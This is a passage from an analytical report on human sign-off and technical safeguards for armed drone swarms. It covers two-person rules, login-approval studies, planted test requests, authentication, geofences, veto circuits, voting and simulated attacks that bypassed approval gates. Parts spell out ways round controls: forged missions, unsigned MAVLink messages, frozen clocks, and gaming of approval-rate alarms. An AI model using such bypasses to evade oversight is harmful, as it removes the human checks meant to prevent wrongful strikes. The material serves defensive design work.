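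Ramos's own experience is a difficult case for the argument. In August 2009, after 20 hours of fighting in the mountains of Afghanistan, Ramos authorised soldiers to open fire. Ramos writes that every input, including radio intercepts and reports from snipers and a machine-gun team, indicated that the enemy was approaching. The soldiers fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. No AI was involved, and Ramos thinks that software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome.

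People can therefore approve the wrong action without a machine misleading them. Agreement between several sources, exhaustion and the expectation of an attack were enough to mislead an experienced officer on the spot. Ramos could at least hear the squad leaders' voices and see the smoke on the ridge. An approver hundreds of kilometres away who sees a label, a confidence score and a few seconds of video has little context.

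## Designing approvals that are harder to fool

The simplest way to help an approver with so little context is to require a second person's approval as well. Suppose each of them wrongly approves 30 per cent of false requests. If they judge independently, both approve a given false request with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If they look at the same falsified picture, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the figure can approach 0.3. Between these extremes it depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. With a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones,

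*P*(both approve) = 0.09 + 0.21*ρ*.

The table applies this to the worked example of attack costs, where each attempt with false evidence costs 6 units, forging a command costs 10 and stealing one approver's credential costs 15.

| Arrangement | False requests approved | Cost of false evidence | Cost of forgery | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 30% | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Two approvers, independent errors | 9% | 67 | 40 | 40 |
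| Two approvers, *ρ* = 0.5 | 19.5% | 31 | 40 | 31 |
| Two approvers, identical errors | 30% | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Two approvers, independent errors, both credentials on one laptop | 9% | 67 | 25 | 25 |

A second approver can double the effort needed for misuse or add nothing to it. To get the benefit, the two approvers need separate equipment and, as far as possible, separate evidence. Neither should see the other's answer before giving their own.

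The second approver also makes legitimate missions slower and less certain. If each approver refuses 10 per cent of genuine requests, independently of the other, the pair refuses 19 per cent. The swarm also has to wait for the slower answer. Suppose review times vary randomly around an average of 30 seconds, as in the queueing example. The chance of an answer within the 18.5 seconds of the Guarded Swarms simulation is then 46 per cent for one person and 21 per cent for both. An enemy who wants to stop the swarm can choose which of the two to jam or attack.

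The case for a second approver is strongest when the first may be corrupt, because better evidence will not help against an insider.

### The nuclear model

The US armed forces have long applied a two-person rule to nuclear weapons. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, at least two screened people who understand the task must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. Each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised action, so a colleague who only countersigns would not satisfy the rule. The chapter gives no error rates for such pairs.

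Some missiles enforced the two-person rule mechanically. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) notes that the crew of a Titan II had to turn two keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. A Department of Defense directive also bars people with access to "Sigma 14" information, which covers ways to defeat a weapon's controls, from two-person teams that may get access to a weapon. By the same reasoning, an engineer who knows how to bypass a swarm's approval gate should not be one of its approvers.

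A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed or launched until someone enters the right code. In the early 1960s, the United States kept many nuclear weapons in Europe and did not fully trust its allies with them. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962), President Kennedy ordered locks for all the weapons assigned to NATO commands. An attached memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, explains that a weapon would not work unless a higher headquarters sent its code. Wiesner expected this to stop a deranged individual and to deter troops from acting without orders. He thought a group that had seized a weapon would be harder to stop, and that doing so would require a mechanism that destroyed the weapon if anyone tried to bypass the lock.

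Two features of these locks would suit a swarm. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, infers from published material that the vital secret is not inside the lock, so someone who takes it apart cannot learn how to arm the weapon. Taking apart a captured drone should likewise not reveal how to arm it. Bellovin also concludes that designers should find the one path that every use of the weapon must take and block that path to avoid the bypass problem.

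A third feature of permissive action links, permanently disabling the weapon after too many wrong codes, is riskier to copy. It makes sense for a bomb because an attacker normally has to get hold of the bomb to enter codes. But a drone receives its codes by radio, so an enemy might be able to disable a whole swarm from a distance by sending wrong ones.

The history of the locks also shows how armed forces can weaken a control that slows them down. Many officers opposed the locks, partly because they feared the weapons would become less reliable. Bellovin reports that the launch code for strategic missiles based in the United States was once 00000000. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) explains that this story concerns a related "use control system" that people often confuse with permissive action links. In either system, a code that everyone knows provides no protection. Wiesner's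 memo describes a legitimate way to get much the same result. Headquarters could release the number early to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would return control to what it had been before the locks. Pre-authorising a swarm gives up the same protection by granting approval early.

This model suits decisions that are rare and important enough to justify a large organisation for each one. It is much harder to apply to a swarm of 200 drones that needs approval for each unit. If two people must review every request and each review takes 30 seconds, the work takes 200 person-minutes, so finishing within a 30-minute flight would require at least seven approvers working without a pause. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that even in nuclear planning, no command system can combine the flexibility that war requires with the tight control needed to prevent unauthorised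 launches.

Permissive action links also do nothing about false evidence, because a deceived commander can still send a valid code.

### Typing a number instead of tapping "yes"

A second source of evidence may help more than a second person looking at the same screen, but only if the approver uses it. The best measurements of whether people use a second source come from computer logins.

Many organisations ask staff to confirm a login by tapping "approve" on their phone. In *Countering Concurrent Login Attacks in "Just Tap" Push-based Authentication*, Prakash, Chua and colleagues (2021) simulated an attacker who already has the password and logs in at the same time as the user, so that two prompts arrive together. Across 75 pairs of users and attackers, only 5 per cent of users raised doubts, and most approved both prompts.

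One remedy is to show a code on both the login screen and the prompt, and ask the user whether they match. *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method* (Jubur, Saxena and Reegu, 2025) tested this with 65 people, who each completed 24 logins. They approved 97 per cent of the genuine requests, but also about half of the false ones, in which the codes differed. Six-character codes worked no better than four-character ones. Participants took about eight seconds on average for both genuine and false requests. Afterwards, 72 per cent said they had always or often checked the code, so asking approvers whether they check is not a reliable test.

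Number matching makes the comparison harder to skip. The login screen shows a two-digit number, and the user has to type it into the phone. *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) describes Microsoft's version, designed to stop attackers who send prompts until someone accepts one. About 1 per cent of users accept a simple prompt the first time they receive one. Weinert reports that number matching, together with details of the login's location and the app involved, eliminated these attacks in live customer environments. This is Microsoft's claim about its own product, made without figures, and it does not separate the effect of the number from that of the added details. It is plausible, though, because someone who gets an unexpected prompt has no number to type.

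Number matching fails if the attacker can get the number to the user, for example by phone or on a fake login page. Prakash and colleagues take a similar approach but replace the number with a simple gesture. In one version, the user drags a key in whichever of eight directions the login screen shows. If two prompts arrive together, their directions will match by chance one time in eight, compared with one in a hundred for a two-digit number. In their main study, they asked 40 people how usable the designs were but did not measure how many attacks the designs stopped.

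Unlike someone logging in, a swarm's approver usually did not start the request. Number matching would carry over most directly when a soldier on the ground asks for a strike. The soldier could read out a number over a separate radio, and the approver would have to type it in before the gate accepted the approval. This would make requests harder to forge or mix up, but it would not reveal whether the soldier was mistaken.

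When the drones make the request themselves, the system could require the approver to mark the target on a recent image from another aircraft instead of tapping "yes". If the approver cannot find the target there, they have a reason to refuse. This would help against a false position or a doctored video, but not against a decoy such as a wooden rocket launcher, which both aircraft would see. Marking the target would also take time. Just comparing two short codes took eight seconds, more than two-fifths of the time available in the Guarded Swarms simulation.

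### Fewer requests, and refusal by default

Each extra request gives an attacker another chance. If an approver approves one false request in ten, and the tries are independent, an attacker succeeds at least once 27 per cent of the time with three tries and 65 per cent with ten. A cap on requests per person limits the number of tries as well as the workload.

Login systems already have such caps. *Broken Access* (2026) describes one in Duo, Cisco's login app, which lets administrators limit how many prompts a user receives in a row. The limit has to be low to make much difference. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* analyses 15,000 attacks with false prompts between June 2023 and May 2024. Users accepted 5 per cent of them, and most of those who accepted had received one to five prompts. Very few had received 20 or more, so a cap of 20 would have prevented almost none of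 the successful attacks.

Microsoft has gone further and withholds some prompts until the user opens the app. Thurrott's *Microsoft Quietly Improved Authenticator Security to Thwart MFA Fatigue Attacks* quotes Weinert as saying that this had prevented more than 6 million notifications, most of them from hackers. Withholding prompts works because genuine users know they are trying to log in and will open the app. A swarm's approver does not know when a drone is waiting, so would miss genuine requests too.

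Airports limit reviewing time instead of the number of requests. The European Union allows security screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over that period. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, cites a study in which detection fell by 2 per cent after ten minutes of heavy work and then declined faster. The initial loss is small, and short shifts require more staff. If an approver could work only 20 minutes in every hour, a post that one person now fills would need three.

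Too little work is also harmful. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich warn that people who monitor passively for long periods lose vigilance and can perform worse when they suddenly have to act. They recommend a moderate workload and a more active role for the operator. A cap should therefore spread requests between people, not just cut the number each one sees.

Requests above the cap should be refused by default when they are for strikes on people. The same default gives logins a lot of protection with little effort. Duo's prompts expire after 60 seconds, and Cisco Talos found that the most common reason attacks failed was that the user did not respond. The default protected these users whether they were suspicious, busy or asleep.

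The default also blocks some genuine requests. *DuoLungo* (2026), a study of Duo's use, found that 4.35 per cent of logins failed because users did not complete the approval. A person who misses a prompt can log in again, but by the time a drone can repeat its request, it may have lost its target or run low on battery. An armed force should therefore use exercises to measure how often operators fail to complete approvals before it relies on the default in combat.

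A refusal can also trigger a response. Microsoft can require a password change after a risky login attempt fails, because a login prompt the user didn't initiate means that the attacker knows the password. A swarm could likewise stop accepting requests from a drone after operators refuse several as suspicious, until someone has checked the drone. The enemy might provoke such refusals to take healthy drones out of service, so the threshold would need to be set carefully.

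### Planted test requests

An organisation can send its approvers false requests to measure how many they catch. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to a 1964 discussion of people who monitored radar screens or inspected industrial products. Airports now use it routinely under the name threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag, and the screener presses a button if anything looks suspicious. The system immediately shows whether the threat was a test.

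Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether screeners' scores on planted images predict how well they detect real prohibited items. They compared 728 screeners' results on about 1.2 million planted images, collected over four years at a European airport, with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners who found more planted images also did better in the covert tests. Those whose image scores were one standard deviation higher had almost 50 per cent higher odds of passing a covert test. For a screener with the average success rate of 79 per cent, that would mean a rise to roughly 85 per cent.

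Screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so a score of 90 per cent does not mean that someone catches 90 per cent of real threats. Some planted images look artificial, and screeners may learn to recognise old ones. The scores also became less useful for telling screeners apart as the average approached 90 per cent. The study examined whether the tests measure skill and did not establish that they improve it. There is good reason to expect some improvement, because people miss fewer targets when targets appear more often.

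Suppose the careful approver gets the 1,000 requests from the earlier example, 10 of them false, plus 30 false requests planted as tests. This approver refuses nine in ten false requests and one in ten genuine ones, so 27 per cent of refusals will be correct, compared with 8 per cent without the tests. The approver will still refuse 99 genuine missions, but gets regular practice at refusing and learns at once when a refusal was correct.

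Adding test requests delays approvals only slightly until the approvers are nearly overloaded. With three approvers and four requests a minute, adding three tests per hundred requests lengthens the average wait from 13 to 15 seconds. At 5.5 requests a minute, it lengthens the wait from 102 to about 160 seconds. A sensible system would stop sending tests when the queue grows, so approvers' performance under heavy load would have to be measured in exercises.

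Buser and colleagues found that a rough comparison between screeners requires about 100 planted images per screener, and that decisions with consequences for an individual require more. At the airport's rate of planted images in 2.9 per cent of bags, a screener would have to review about 3,400 images to see 100 planted ones. Someone who reviewed 71 detections an hour, the average rate of Ukraine's Avengers system, would reach that number in about 49 hours. An approver who decided on 20 strikes a week would need more than three years. Planted tests therefore suit the high-volume work for which the nuclear model is impractical, while approvers who make few decisions need concentrated practice in a simulator.

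Airports can reuse images of familiar weapons, but an enemy will look for a deception that is not in the test library. The tests for a swarm should include fakes that have already fooled its software, because those are the ones an approver will face. The gate also has to discard any approval of a planted strike request, a safeguard airports don't need, and nobody should be able to turn a test into a live request by changing its label.

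The immediate feedback can also mislead people. Buser and colleagues mention that screeners may wrongly conclude that a bag is safe once the system tells them their alarm was not a test. An approver might similarly refuse a strange request, learn that it was not a test, and decide that it must be legitimate. If there is time, it would be safer to send such a request to a second approver without sharing the first one's opinion.

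### When nearly everything gets approved

The Cipher Brief proposes that armed forces treat approval rates near 100 per cent under heavy load as a warning that people are rubber-stamping the software's recommendations. It also proposes that they regularly audit how often people overrule or change those recommendations, and change how the software sorts requests if the audits reveal a problem. Treating high approval rates as a warning would at least stop commanders from presenting them as a success.

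A high approval rate may mean only that the software proposes good targets. If one request in a hundred is false, a perfect approver approves 99 per cent of requests and one who never looks approves 100 per cent. A batch of 200 requests has a 13 per cent chance of containing no false ones, in which case the two approvers have identical records.

An alarm based on the approval rate can even flag the wrong person. If one request in a hundred were false, a perfect approver would approve 99 per cent of requests. The participants in the study by Jubur and colleagues, who let half of the attacks through, would approve about 96.6 per cent. An alarm set at 98 per cent would therefore go off for the perfect approver but not for the participants. Approvers who knew about the alarm could also avoid setting it off by refusing a few genuine requests at random.

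A change in someone's approval rate is more informative than its level. If an approver accepts 92 per cent of requests on quiet days and 99.5 per cent on busy ones, and the requests are of similar quality, the approver is probably checking less on busy days. But the quality may also change, for example when an assault puts more real vehicles in view. Decision times help to identify people who answer too fast to have read the request, although participants in Jubur and colleagues' study spent as long on false requests as on genuine ones and still approved half of the false ones.

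Planted requests provide the missing comparison because the organisation knows the right answers. An approver who accepts 99 per cent of live requests but refuses nine in ten planted ones is probably working with good software. If the same approver also accepts most of the planted ones, the high approval rate is a sign of carelessness, or of a task that allows too little time or evidence to do it well. Giving several approvers the same planted requests would help distinguish these two causes, since nearly all the approvers will do badly if the task is at fault.

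## How human sign-off compares with technical safeguards

Training and testing approvers can't stop a command that never reaches them. Guarded Swarms reports a test in which a forged mission, sent straight to the dispatch software, directed a drone towards a building without anyone's approval. A safety device on the drone stopped it about 6 metres from the building. The five main technical safeguards are authenticated commands, limits stored on board, monitors that switch to a safe mode, an independent veto, and voting among the units. Fatigue doesn't affect them and most act in well under a second, but each covers only some of the ways a swarm can do harm.

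### Authenticated and encrypted commands

Authentication lets a drone check who sent a message. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the message, and the drone rejects any message whose code doesn't match. Encryption is a separate protection that hides the content. Authentication matters more than secrecy for approvals, although an enemy who can read them may learn what the swarm is about to strike.

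Many small drones fly without either human sign-off or technical safeguards. MAVLink is a common protocol for messages between drones and ground stations. NVD's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, warns that MAVLink doesn't require authentication by default. Anyone with access to an unprotected drone's MAVLink interface can therefore send it any message. A US government security team rated the severity of the weakness 9.3 out of 10.

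PX4, the open-source autopilot that Guarded Swarms also uses, already has a remedy. It can sign each message, which adds 13 bytes. However, according to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, signing is off until the owner turns it on and loads a key. If the key is missing, the autopilot accepts every message whatever the setting, so this safeguard fails open. Even with signing on, the autopilot accepts a few kinds of unsigned message, including collision warnings, because the equipment that sends them may not support signing.

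PX4 stores its signing key on a memory card in the drone and uses the same key to create and check signatures. Anyone who recovers the key from a crashed drone can therefore sign messages to every drone that shares it. Giving each drone its own key would limit the damage to that one drone.

Authentication proves only that a message came from someone with the right key. An order from a corrupt officer or someone who stole the key therefore passes the check, as does an approval from someone deceived by false evidence.

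### Limits stored on board

A geofence is a boundary that the autopilot compares with the drone's position. The simplest version described in PX4's *Geofence* is a cylinder around the launch point, with a maximum radius and height. The owner chooses what happens when the drone crosses the boundary, and the mildest option is only a warning. An armed swarm would need a setting that prevents the attack. Each drone can store the other limits of a bounded approval, such as the type of target and the number of strikes, in the same way.

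A geofence cannot keep a drone inside a boundary if the drone cannot determine its position. In March and April 2026, four Ukrainian drones carrying explosives crashed in Finland. Finnish investigators concluded that jammed satellite navigation and the weather had pushed them off course (Lehto, 2026). NATO also shot down a drone over Estonia during what a military statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW described as heavy electronic warfare. It is unclear whether any of these drones had a geofence, but a geofence that relied on satellite navigation would have been unreliable under the same jamming.

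Limits on the type of target depend on recognition software, which decoys and camouflage can fool. Limits also protect only against people who can't change them. If the key used to command the swarm can also be used to move its geofence, someone who steals the key can move the geofence and then order the strike.

### Monitors that switch to a safe mode

In the Simplex architecture, a complex program flies the drone until a monitor detects a problem and switches control to a much simpler program that engineers have been able to check thoroughly. The switch has to happen early enough for the simpler program to recover.

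Ordinary autopilots have similar safeguards. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* describes how another open-source autopilot compares its sensors and rates the reliability of its compass, position and speed readings. If any two ratings are bad for a full second, it triggers a failsafe. A sudden jump in the satellite position conflicts with the drone's motion sensors, but a slow drift, like the one that misled the yacht crew in Humphreys' experiment, conflicts less and may go unnoticed.

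*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) describes a swarm in which a drone with a critical fault abandons its mission and alerts the others. If it can still fly under control, the swarm gives it an easier job, such as relaying radio messages from high altitude. If it makes an emergency landing or stops communicating, the swarm removes it from the roster.

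Some monitors are designed to detect attacks as well as faults. FIU News' *shield activated researchers build a defense to protect drones from cyberattacks* describes one from Florida International University that uses machine learning to recognise the traces of different attacks. In laboratory tests that combined real hardware with simulation, the system took an average of 0.21 seconds to detect an attack and 0.36 seconds to recover.

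A monitor of this kind has nothing to detect when a healthy drone flies smoothly to the wrong target. An enemy who can imitate a fault may also be able to take healthy drones out of the mission. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* also objects that these monitors are usually software, so an attacker who takes over the drone's computer may control the monitor too.

### An independent veto at the actuators

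*Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* puts the last check in analogue circuits between the flight controller and the motors. The circuits limit or cut thrust when the drone tilts too far, comes too close to an obstacle, draws too much current or overheats. Each can intervene on its own. They run no software, so malware cannot infect them.

A collision guard cannot distinguish a lawful target from an unlawful one. Suppose a drone hovers level, 30 metres above a school bus, and drops a bomb. None of the safety circuits intervenes, because they measure only the drone's physical state, and the drone is not tilting, overheating or close to an obstacle.

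One-way attack drones have to collide with their targets, so a guard that prevents every collision would also prevent every strike. The designer must therefore provide a way to lift the guard for the final dive. The guard can enforce human sign-off in hardware if only a valid approval can lift it, but it is no longer independent if the flight software can lift it too. The Guarded Swarms experiments don't cover this case, because their interceptor only follows its target.

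### Voting among the units

Instead of trusting one drone, a swarm can ask several and act on the majority's answer. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, worked out how many liars such a group can tolerate. If *f* of the *n* units may lie and the messages are unsigned, the honest units can be sure of reaching agreement only if

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

A group of ten units can tolerate three faulty ones, and a group of 200 can tolerate 66, but a group of three cannot tolerate any. Suppose unit A orders unit C to attack, but unit B tells C that A ordered a retreat. C cannot tell whether A gave conflicting orders or B sent a false report. If A signed its orders, B could not forge one, so signatures allow a group to tolerate more faulty units.

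In *Swarm Oracle*, Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested voting on 12 small wheeled robots that had to agree on the colour of a landmark. Up to four of them colluded by reporting the wrong landmark, refusing to vote or obstructing the other robots. The group decided once robots holding two-thirds of the reputation points at stake had taken part. It never reached a wrong agreement in 160 physical runs with attackers. Four attackers among 12 robots is one more than the classical formula allows, and the margin was thin, since four attackers ended up with more than 60 per cent of the reputation points in 5 of 400 longer simulated runs.

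The attackers could also interfere without lying. Three or four of them could form a wall in front of the landmark and keep the others away. Pacheco and colleagues consider physical interference an open problem.

Voting works much less well when units influence each other. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Consensus-Based Cooperative Sensing Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks*, simulated swarms of 300 to 500 drones, in which each drone adjusted its judgment to match those of ten neighbours. Malicious drones kept repeating the same false report. Honest neighbours adopted it and passed it on, until about 60 per cent of the honest drones were wrong. The accuracy of a standard method of combining the reports, which assumed that the drones erred independently, then fell to almost zero.

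Ren and colleagues' own method predicted how the error would spread and corrected for it. It remained almost perfectly accurate under most attacks, even some in which malicious drones outnumbered honest ones. This doesn't contradict the classical bound, because a trusted centre combined the reports using the known statistical pattern of the attackers' lies. If a group of drones is known to always lie, for example, the centre can reverse their answers. Attackers who change their tactics would be harder to correct for, a problem the researchers leave to future work.

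A vote also can't correct a mistake that every unit makes. If 200 drones with the same recognition software see a wooden decoy rocket launcher, they may all vote to attack it.

### What happened when researchers attacked Guarded Swarms

The researchers tested four attacks on the full simulation and ran each configuration at least ten times. They also tested the safety board, which decides when to veto, on its own.

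| Attack | Configuration | Result in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Forged mission | The control program enforces the veto | No collisions, closest approach 6.23 metres on average |
| Forged mission | An independent gate enforces the veto | No collisions, closest approach 6.30 metres on average |
| Compromised control program | The control program enforces the veto | 10 collisions at 4.94 metres per second |
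| Compromised control program | An independent gate enforces the veto | No collisions, stopped 5.88 metres away on average |
| Forged sensor data | The supervisor approves | 10 false threats, 10 missions |
| Forged sensor data | The supervisor refuses | 10 false threats, no missions |
| Safety board's clock held at zero | Sensors working normally | Vehicle grounded in all 10 |
| None | Clock and sensors working normally | Vehicle operated in all 10 |
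| None, board tested alone | Clock running, sensors stop | Veto in all 10, after about 5 seconds |
| Clock frozen at a plausible time, board tested alone | Sensors stop | No veto in any run |
| Clock frozen at a plausible time, board tested alone | Obstacle 5 metres away | Veto in all 10, after about 0.09 seconds |

The forged mission worked because the swarm's internal network did not check who had sent it. The dispatch software accepted the mission and sent the nearest drone towards a building. The attacker did not have to deceive the approver or steal a credential. The attack had not compromised the control program, which turns tasks into movements, so the program still obeyed the veto and adding an independent gate made no real difference.

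When the researchers corrupted the control program itself, the safety board correctly ordered the drone to stop, but the program ignored the order. About 18 unsafe commands reached the autopilot in each run, and the drone hit the building every time. After the researchers added a separate gate between the control program and the autopilot, the same board stopped the drone in every run, within about 95 milliseconds of the laser sensor detecting the building less than 10 metres away. A veto therefore has to act at a point that the compromised part cannot bypass.

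The margin was 6 metres because the researchers had set the veto to trigger at 10 metres, and a drone flying at 5 metres per second needs about 4 metres to stop. Most of the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so with the same braking force, a drone flying twice as fast would need about 15 metres and would hit the building. The trigger distance has to suit the drone's top speed, and the sensor has to detect obstacles at that distance.

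The software accepted forged sensor data as real in every run. The veto did not intervene because the flight was physically safe, so the outcome depended entirely on the supervisor's answer. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* calls human authorisation the only digital barrier against forged evidence. Since the supervisor was a script, the runs don't show how strong that barrier is. An approver who accepts nine in ten such requests would stop only a tenth of these attacks.

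The clock attacks caused opposite failures. The board blocked everything when its clock was at zero. When the clock was frozen at a plausible time, old data never appeared out of date, so the board kept using data from sensors that had stopped working, although it still reacted to a new reading of a nearby obstacle. A separate timer that the attacker cannot reach would fix both failures, and the planned analogue circuits need no clock.

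Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 28 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A more serious limitation is that the board, the gate and the software they guarded all ran on one computer. The experiments show that the logic works, but not that a separate circuit would survive an attacker who controlled the drone's whole computer. The simulated veto also changed the autopilot's target position, whereas the planned board would cut power to the motors. Nobody attacked the gate itself or tried the veto on a real aircraft in wind and rain.

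### Which safeguard stops which attack

The table assumes that every safeguard is switched on and works as designed. The attacker's goal is to make the swarm strike the wrong target, except in the jamming row, where it is to stop the mission.

| Attack | Authenticated commands | Limits on board | Monitor with safe mode | Independent veto | Voting among units | Human sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
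| Forged command | Yes: the forger has no key | Partly: only if the target is outside the limits | Partly: only if the drone behaves abnormally | Partly: prevents unsafe flight, not a wrong strike | Partly: exposes orders that only some units received | Yes, if no command can bypass the gate |
| Stolen credential | No: the signature is genuine | Partly: if the credential can't change the limits | No: the order looks normal | Partly: prevents only unsafe flight | No: every unit receives a valid order | Partly: fails if the thief has the approver's credential |
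| False evidence | Partly: blocks injected data, not decoys | Partly: restricts where the mistake can happen | Partly: notices sensors that disagree | No: the drone can fly safely to the wrong target | Partly: helps if units make different errors | Partly: depends on what the approver notices |
| Compromised unit | No: the unit has valid keys | Partly: if its software can't change them | Partly: if the monitor runs separately | Partly: prevents only unsafe flight | Partly: outvotes its reports but can't stop it | Partly: if separate hardware locks the weapon |
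| Jammed link | No: the message doesn't arrive | No: they still apply but don't restore the link | Partly: may save the drone but not the mission | No: prevents crashes but doesn't restore the link | Partly: if links between units still work | No: the approval can't arrive |
| Insider misuse | No: the insider has a valid key | Partly: if someone else sets them | No: nothing is malfunctioning | No: a wrong strike can be a safe flight | No: the units obey a valid order | Partly: fails if the insider is the only approver |

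Authentication guards against forged commands with less effort than human sign-off does. The only useful controls against insiders depend on a second person, who either approves the strike or sets limits that the insider can't change.

How well a human veto protects against a compromised drone depends on what the swarm carries. The veto protects very well against a crash into a building, but not at all against a bomb dropped on the wrong people. It therefore covers most of the harm that an unarmed delivery drone can do, but much less of the harm that an armed one can do.

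### Speed, scaling and cost

The available measurements come from very different tasks, but the differences are large enough to be informative.

| Safeguard | Time | How researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check on a drone joining the swarm | About 7 milliseconds | Simulation |
| Independent veto | About 95 milliseconds | Simulation |
| Monitor that detects an attack and recovers | About 0.6 seconds | Laboratory tests with real hardware |
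| Person comparing two short codes | About 8 seconds | Login study |
| Vote by 12 wheeled robots, four of them hostile | 6 minutes at first, later 3.7 | Simulation |

The voting times would be shorter for aircraft, because these robots had to drive to the landmark before they could report its colour. Even so, voting is a poor way to control anything urgent. The design in *Toward Blockchain-Assisted Zero-Trust Secure Communication* (2026) keeps voting separate from the drones' real-time messages.

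Technical checks also scale better than people. *Group Authentication for Drone Swarms* (Aydin, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a few drones verify newcomers as a group, without checking each one with a mobile network's central servers. It estimates that admitting 100 drones this way would take about 0.6 seconds instead of 2.2. Geofences and vetoes work separately on each drone, so adding drones doesn't slow them down. Voting, however, needs more messages as the group grows. If every unit reports to every other, ten units send 90 messages in each round and 200 units send 39,800, but a larger group can tolerate more faulty members.

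Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026) argue in *SHIELD* that people cannot effectively supervise more than about a dozen drones. The OFFSET commander handled far more, but gave broad orders instead of judging each drone's actions. The system in *SHIELD*, which is unrelated to the Florida monitor, measures how uncertain each drone's software is and refers only ambiguous cases to a person. In simulations with 8 to 32 drones, it required 53 per cent fewer human interventions than other methods, though the workload would fall by less if the remaining cases were the hardest. An enemy could also avoid human review by supplying false evidence that lowers the measured uncertainty, so strikes on people should always require human review.

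The system detected more than 80 per cent of compromised drones, with fewer than 15 per cent false positives. If 4 drones in a swarm of 32 were compromised, then at exactly those rates it would catch about three of them and flag about four healthy ones. Those false positives are tolerable if a flagged drone only loses its vote, but they are a significant loss if the swarm sends flagged drones home.

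Human sign-off adds little to the price of each drone, but it requires trained staff for as long as the swarm operates. Cryptographic signing adds 13 bytes to each message, or 650 bytes a second for a drone that sends 50 messages a second, but managing the keys is the larger burden. A veto needs a circuit on every vehicle. If that circuit cost $100, it would add about 0.3 per cent to the price of a $35,000 LUCAS drone but 25 per cent to the price of a $400 attack drone, so armed forces may be tempted to leave the veto off the cheap drones they would use in the largest numbers.

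### When several safeguards fail together

Having many safeguards helps only if the same attack doesn't defeat them all. Suppose each of three safeguards misses one attack in ten. If they fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if 2 per cent of attacks disable a component that all three need, about 21 in 1,000 get through.

Human sign-off and technical safeguards may depend on the same clock. Approvals expire after a set time, signed messages carry time stamps to prevent replay, on-board limits may end at a certain hour, and the safety board checks the age of its sensor data. If these four safeguards share a clock, an attacker who controls it can weaken them all at once. Drones often get the time from satellite navigation, so spoofing its signals might affect the clock as well as the geofence.

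Software updates are another shared weakness. If one update can change the recognition software, the geofence and the approval gate on every drone, whoever controls the update controls all three. A veto in a separate circuit avoids this, which is a good reason to pay for the circuit even though it can do so little.

A human approver usually doesn't fail for the same technical reasons as software, since malware on a drone can't infect a person. But false evidence can deceive both the approver and the software. This is less likely if the approver also has a separate source of information.

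### Could technical limits replace the approver?

Supporters of technical limits reasonably argue that people get tired, fail to spot false requests and sometimes take bribes. A geofence or a list of permitted targets applies the same rule every time and doesn't depend on an operator's reply, which jamming could block.

This argument holds where nearly everything within the limits is acceptable to attack, as with an interceptor that is permitted to hit only small uncrewed aircraft over a closed stretch of sea.

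Technical limits are a much weaker safeguard for strikes on land. A limit that allows attacks on armoured vehicles also allows an attack on one whose crew is trying to surrender, or one surrounded by civilians. Engineers can add rules for cases they foresee, but the software must then reliably recognise surrender or a crowd, even though an enemy may be trying to deceive it. A person can also miss these things, but has a chance to refuse a strike that the rules allow.

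Technical limits still require human approval, because someone has to choose the area, the targets and the duration in advance. This is pre-authorisation, so the disagreement is over whether someone should check again once the swarm has identified a specific target. A second check is most useful when the situation can change after launch and the approver will have information the planner lacked. It adds much less if the approver would see only the software's label for the target.

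### Could the approver replace technical limits?

A swarm needs technical safeguards even when a person is responsible for it, and this need is clearer than the need for the person. The forged mission and the compromised control program both bypassed human approval. A person would also be too slow to prevent the crash, because a drone flying at 5 metres per second covers the last 10 metres in two seconds.

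Human sign-off and technical safeguards can also make each other more valuable. In the worked example of attack costs, an attacker could use a bypass to misuse the swarm for 10 units, however good the approver was. Closing the bypass with authentication raises the cost to 12 units if the approver catches half of the false requests and to 24 if the approver catches three-quarters, so authentication adds much more when the approver is careful.

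Human sign-off needs technical enforcement, since software usually checks whether a valid approval has arrived. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes moving that check into a programmable chip. The AI software could still suggest missions, but the chip would block any that lacked an approval or arrived outside the permitted time. The design is still a concept, with no prototype or measurements. It is also unclear how to update the chip's rules during a mission, when drones join or leave the swarm, without also letting an attacker change them.

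## What laws and military rules require

An armed force can leave out an approval gate, or switch it off, unless its government's rules forbid that. Such rules can require a person's approval for each use of force, a looser form of human judgment, or a system that resists enemy interference. The main American rule requires human judgment and resistance to interference, but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike.

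### Directive 3000.09

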